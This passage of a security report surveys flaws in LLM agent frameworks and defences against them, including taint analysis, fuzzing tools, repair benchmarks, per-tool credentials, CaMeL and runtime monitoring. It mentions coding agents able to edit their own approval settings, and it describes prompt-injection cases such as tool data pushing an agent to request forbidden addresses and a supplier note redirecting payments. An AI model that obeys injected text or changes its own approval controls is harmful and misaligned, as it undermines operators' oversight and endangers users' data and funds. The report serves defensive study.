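Defenders benefit from published weights partly because they often work with confidential material. After a break-in, a company can use a self-hosted model to examine its logs without sending customers' data to a provider. A security team can also use one to analyse malware, which a hosted model might refuse to do because the request looks criminal. Researchers need weights for experiments such as hostile fine-tuning, and published weights let others repeat those experiments. In the GTG-1002 case, only Anthropic could examine the evidence, which is a disadvantage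 of relying on a provider's records. However, an attacker who self-hosts a model may leave no records outside their own computer.

Publishing attack toolkits raises a similar question, but the benefits may be less evenly spread. A company with a security team can run HexStrike on its own network and fix what it finds. The FortiGate attackers succeeded mainly against organisations that had left weak passwords on exposed devices, and which seem unlikely to test themselves with such a toolkit. Those organisations could have stopped the attack more simply by taking the management pages off the internet or requiring a second login factor.

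## Finding, repairing and containing the flaws

Semantic Kernel's hotel search let a city name reach a function that ran it as Python, and LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer let a filter key become part of a database query. In both, text that an outsider could influence reached an operation that could do damage. Security researchers call such flaws taint-style vulnerabilities. They have looked for them in ordinary software for decades, often with taint analysis:

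1. Mark every value that an outsider can influence, such as a web request or an uploaded file. These values are "tainted".
2. Follow the marks through the program. If the code copies a tainted value or joins it to other text, the result is tainted too. A check that makes the value safe removes the mark.
3. Report every place where a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation, known as a sink. Running a command and opening a file are typical sinks.

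A tool can look for flaws by reading the source code (static analysis) or by observing the program as it runs (dynamic analysis). Static analysis covers code that rarely runs, but it may report routes through the program that no real input could take. Dynamic analysis shows that a route works, but only for the inputs tested.

### A language model on the route

A static analysis tool can usually analyze a function's code to determine whether its output depends on its input. It can't do this with a language model, because the code doesn't show which words of the prompt will appear in the reply. If the tool treats every reply as tainted, it will flag almost every function the agent can call, but if it treats replies as safe, it will miss flaws like the one in the hotel search.

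The model also chooses which function runs. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in a popular open-source agent that looked up whichever tool the model named and called it. One of the agent's three tools searched documents with a permission check, and under certain conditions it ran part of the search text as Python. The line of code that made the call didn't name this tool, so a static analyzer couldn't determine from that line where the call led. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to write a request that would make the model choose this tool and pass the text on unchanged. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

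### Four tools for finding flaws

LLMSmith (2024) searches a program's code for chains of function calls that lead from a point users can reach to a sink. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study, apparently this one, that found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports 13 flaws in six frameworks, and flaws in 17 of 51 applications. These numbers probably come from an early version of the same work.

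A chain of calls doesn't prove that harmful text can travel along it. Liu and colleagues report that 100% of the flaws flagged by their own tool, AgentFuzz, were real. That share was 33 times LLMSmith's, which implies that about 3% of LLMSmith's reports in that comparison were real flaws.

AgentFuzz uses fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks. It finds chains of calls that end in a sink, then has a language model write ordinary requests that should trigger them, using the function names as clues. It runs each request and measures how close the agent came to the sink. It rewrites the most promising requests, changing either the task or the words that become the tool's argument.

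AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, including 24 that existing tools had missed. Its precision was perfect, largely because it reports a flaw only after triggering it. Precision doesn't measure how many flaws a tool overlooks.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for routes from prompts to any kind of dangerous operation and reported tainted routes across 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and had fixed five.

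The newest of the four tools, AgentLens (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is for developers examining an agent before release. It first draws a graph of the agent's parts and their connections. It adds suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards to the graph, then looks for paths from outside input to dangerous operations. A language model writes a conversation of up to five turns to test each path. AgentLens counts a flaw only if the test causes a real security violation, and human experts then review the flaw.

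| Tool | Method | Programs | Flaws | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Reads code for chains of calls | 11 frameworks | 19 | About 3% precision in AgentFuzz's comparison |
| AgentFuzz | Runs agents on generated requests | 20 web-based agents | 34 | No false alarms |
| TaintP2X | Traces tainted routes from prompts | 75 repositories | 7 confirmed by developers | Developers fixed five |
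| AgentLens | Maps the agent, then tests conversations | 5 coding agents | 44 | No false alarms and five misses in a test on OpenClaw |

The totals can't be used to rank the tools, because each team tested different programs and counted different things as flaws. Some of AgentLens's findings are successful prompt injections with no obviously faulty line of code. In one, an attacker supplied a coding standard that led the coding agent Aider to write insecure database queries. A tool that looks only for untrusted data reaching a security-sensitive operation wouldn't count this.

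*AGENTLENS* reports in its abstract that it detects 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities as AgentFuzz. That ratio comes from Langflow alone, where AgentLens found 11 flaws and AgentFuzz found three. On Aider, a command-line coding assistant, AgentLens found eight and AgentFuzz found none, but Liu and colleagues had evaluated AgentFuzz on agents with web interfaces. None of the 30 requests that AgentFuzz generated for Aider reached a sink. AgentFuzz also tests only single requests, so it can miss a flaw that appears after several steps. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) also looks for flaws that involve several tools in sequence.

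Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on a version of OpenClaw with 20 known flaws. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. This test is more informative than a count of new discoveries because it shows how many flaws the tool missed. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, might have memorized the published flaws during training, the researchers asked it to find them without the rest of AgentLens. It found none in one attempt and two in each of two others.

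An examination took about 40 minutes per agent, so a developer could reasonably run one before each major release.

### How many flaws need a model

Conventional security tools can find many flaws in AI software, because an attacker often doesn't need the model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers read the records and judged 2,772 unrelated to language models. Another 75 affected software built around a model but could be exploited without it. Exploiting the remaining 41 (1.4%) required the model to produce or choose something harmful.

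In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that a much higher share of flaws were specific to agents (82 of 221, or 37%). They studied 50 popular agent applications, whereas the larger collection includes general AI libraries that don't call tools. Their definition of an agent-specific flaw is also wider and covers, for example, unsafe loading of documents into an agent's knowledge base.

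The most common cause of flaws in the collection was a tool that used the model's output as an argument without proper checks. It accounted for 52 of the 221 flaws, all of them among the 68 flaws in tools.

### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues turned their 41 model-dependent flaws and the 75 related ones into LiLCVE, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can repair the code. A repair counts only if the program still builds, blocks every variant of the attack in the tests, and does everything it did before. The tests replay fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so they can check how the surrounding code handles a bad output, but not how often a model would produce one.

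The researchers combined five repair systems with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 model-dependent flaws, compared with 36.6% of the other 75. Two systems running GPT-4o repaired only three of the 41. The best combination, the repair agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 (54%), almost the same share as for the other flaws (56%).

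Its results also varied with what the program did with the model's output:

| Use of the model's output | Flaws | Repaired by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Run as code or an expression | 20 | 15 |
| Run as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Choose a tool or its arguments | 7 | 2 |
| Display formatted content | 4 | 1 |
| Pass through a parser or similar code | 3 | 2 |

Code execution flaws are probably easier to repair because the dangerous line is easy to find. Most of the other groups are too small to give reliable rates.

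About 72% of the failed attempts that produced a patch met only one of the two main requirements. They either left some form of the attack working or blocked it by breaking a normal function. One flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, let a model-written query attach a new database file and so create files on the server. A repair agent blocked queries that contained certain words, including harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to block the action itself, however the query was worded.

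In another case, a chatbot displayed HTML from the model without sanitizing it. The repair agent sanitized the HTML at one point in the program, but some messages reached the screen by another route. The developers' repair sanitized all messages just before display. Both human repairs put the check at the sink, which every route passes through.

The model-dependent flaws also needed larger repairs, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others. Automated repair produces useful drafts, but a team that accepted patches without testing them would often leave the vulnerability in place.

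### Repairs by developers

Developers have trouble with these flaws too. Shen and colleagues use "security debt" for risks that remain in software because nobody has properly dealt with them. Developers had tried to fix or reduce 159 of the 221 flaws, with a median time of 11 days. The attempt worked for 116, although 12 of those repairs depended on users configuring the software correctly. Attackers could still exploit the other 43. Including the 62 that developers had not addressed, nearly half of the flaws lacked an effective repair.

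Of the 43 failures, 24 relied on incomplete filtering of dangerous input, and 17 relied only on a warning or on moving the code to a package labelled experimental. LangChain moved PALChain, which answered arithmetic and logic questions by running Python written by a model, to such a package. Its developers blocked dangerous operations, then blocked others that researchers found. Eventually a LangChain developer acknowledged that filtering out bad operations could never guarantee safety. An allowlist would have been safer, but it would have limited the questions PALChain could answer.

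Developers sometimes decide against this trade-off. MetaGPT, a framework whose agents write software, has to run the code it writes to test it. A user might legitimately ask for a program that deletes files, so banning deletion would break a normal task. A Langflow developer argued that even a sandbox would not stop a determined attacker and that administrators shouldn't let clients execute code. Langflow has since added an optional sandbox.

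Of the attempted repairs, 93 used filtering and only two used an isolated environment. Filtering usually takes a few extra lines of code, while isolation can require changes to how the whole application runs. For tools like MetaGPT's, though, isolation is the more promising repair because it doesn't have to distinguish good code from bad.

### What a count of papers can show

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 search results. Of the 85 papers, 56 (66%) addressed attacks on an agent's input, such as prompt injection, and only four (4.7%) addressed attacks on its actions, a category that covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape.

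The figure of four depends on how the reviewers classified each paper. Their table of vulnerability types cites nine works under actions, which would be about 11% if all nine belong to the 85. Many attacks involve both input and action, so an injected instruction that makes an agent run code could reasonably count as either or both.

A count of papers measures researchers' attention. Hossain and colleagues conclude that this attention doesn't match real-world risk, but they would need a separate measure of risk to show that. Attacks on input are also easier to study, since they often require only access to a model, while studying sandbox escapes requires a complete agent. A paper that reports 34 new flaws counts the same as one that reports none, and the count may leave out security companies' advisories entirely.

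The review supports the narrower conclusion that even nine papers are few for a category that includes the most common cause of flaws in Shen and colleagues' collection. The review stops at December 2025, so it doesn't cover TaintP2X, AgentLens or LiLCVE.

### Isolation and its openings

No search will find every flaw, so an operator also has to limit what an attacker can gain from those that remain. Process isolation runs risky code in an environment with its own files and few permissions. A container separates programs but shares the host's operating system kernel. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which usually gives stronger separation but uses more computing resources.

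Isolation fails if an agent can reach outside its sandbox or run without it. Microsoft's download helper let a model write files outside an otherwise working sandbox, and CrewAI's tool stopped using its container when Docker was unavailable. Operators should list everything that gives the agent access outside the sandbox, including shared folders and helper functions, and make the agent stop if the sandbox becomes unavailable.

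Even a perfect sandbox can hold credentials that an attacker can use without escaping. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs code inside a container can take the model key stored there or delete records in a connected database.

### One compromised process, two sets of keys

Suppose the invoice system's PDF reader has a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the reader's process by sending a malicious invoice. In one version of the system, all the tools share that process, and its environment variables hold long-lived keys for the file store, the orders database, email and payments.

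In the other version, each tool runs in a separate process with its own account and key. The PDF reader's key gives access only to the current invoice and expires after 15 minutes. The PDF reader can't access the other processes' memory or keys.

| Attacker's aim | Shared, long-lived keys | One narrow key per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read other invoices | Can read the whole file store | Can read only the current invoice |
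| Change orders | Can change any order the database key covers | Has no database key |
| Send email | Can send mail as the company | Has no email key |
| Pay an account | Can request any payment the key allows | Has no payment key |
| Use stolen keys later | Can use them until somebody replaces them | Has at most 15 minutes |

Both versions have the same faulty PDF reader, but in the first it gives the attacker control of the company's payments. Giving each tool its own key would help much less if one process held all the keys, because the attacker could collect them all.

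Short-lived keys mainly help after the attacker has lost access. Someone who still controls the reader can request a new key whenever the old one expires, unless the system issues keys only for particular jobs. The service that issues keys also becomes a valuable target. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it in the "trusted computing base", the components whose failure would undermine the whole system's security.

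The payment process still has to check the amount against the order, because the reader's output can be false even when the processes have separate keys. The payment key should also work only for accounts already on file, in case an attacker compromises the payment process instead.

### Outbound traffic and approval

The PDF reader doesn't need to contact the internet. If the network blocks all its outgoing connections except the one to the file store, an attacker who runs code in the reader will find it much harder to send data out or download more tools. Agents that browse the web need wider access, but the operator can still block their connections to internal addresses and services that hold cloud credentials.

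The network or the application has to enforce these limits. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested seven models in an application where an attacker tried to make the agent request forbidden addresses. Listing the allowed addresses in the prompt and telling the model to refuse others stopped every direct attack, but some attacks still worked when the malicious instruction arrived in data returned by a tool. A firewall applies the same list regardless of what the model has read.

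Better instructions can still reduce the number of attempts that reach the firewall. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes using MCP tool descriptions for this purpose, as a complement to other defences.

Stolen data can also leave through an allowed destination. An agent with permission to send email can put a confidential file in a message, and the firewall will detect only a normal connection to the mail server. The operator can require a person to approve actions like this.

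Approval works best for a few consequential actions, because people stop reading prompts that appear constantly. The request should show the action's effect, such as the amount and full account number for a payment, instead of the model's summary. The software should carry out exactly what the person approved and ask again if any argument changes. The *Takedown* attacks on coding agents showed that the agent must not be able to edit the approval settings or decide which actions need approval.

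### CaMeL

A stricter approach prevents untrusted text from choosing actions in the first place. CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads outside material. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, runs between them. In the invoice system it could work like this:

1. The planning model reads the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the order number and amount, looks up the order, and drafts a reply.
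2. The interpreter runs this program. To extract the order number and amount, it gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the requested values.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The amount keeps its "supplier" label, and so does anything calculated from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policy. The policy might allow the supplier's amount in a draft but forbid paying an account number taken from an invoice.

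CaMeL uses a form of taint analysis that runs while the agent works and can block a call before it reaches the sink. A note in a supplier's invoice with instructions to use a new bank account can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the note. The note may mislead the second model, but that model has no tools to act on it. CaMeL doesn't check whether the amount on the invoice is correct.

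The protection makes some tasks difficult or impossible. If an employee asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the planning model can't write the steps in advance because they are in the untrusted text. The operator also has to write policies for each tool that are strict enough to stop attacks without blocking legitimate work.

The leak in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that CaMeL needs adjustment for systems with several agents. Each message between agents has to carry the labels, and the receiving agent has to respect them.

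### Runtime detection

Monitoring can catch attacks that get past these limits. Microsoft recommends combining signals from the model, such as a prompt that looks like an attack, with signals from the computer that runs the agent. An agent that finds hotels doesn't need to open a command line or put a script in the Windows startup folder, so either event justifies an immediate alarm. An alarm for opening a command line would be nearly useless for a coding agent, which does so routinely.

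Host monitoring also misses attacks that use an agent's tools as intended. If a false error message persuades the payment agent to change a supplier's bank details, no unusual program starts. To catch this, the operator would need a business rule, such as an alert when somebody changes a supplier's bank details shortly before a large payment.

An attack can finish before anyone responds to an alert. On one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys, a program collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. A person is unlikely to read an alert and disconnect a server that quickly. Software can stop the process faster, but it will sometimes stop legitimate work, and it can't retrieve data that has already been sent.

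Operators can still use logs to look for past attacks. For the hotel-search flaw, Microsoft tells them to work out when they first installed a vulnerable version and when they upgraded, then search the logs from that whole period for suspicious programs and connections. If they find any, they should replace every credential the agent could reach and check the systems those credentials give access to.

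Microsoft's sample searches cover only the last 30 days and identify agents partly by looking for "Semantic Kernel" in a program's command line or folder. An operator who ran the vulnerable version for longer, or whose agent has an unrelated name, has to adapt the searches. Otherwise, an empty result could mean only that they didn't cover the right period or program.
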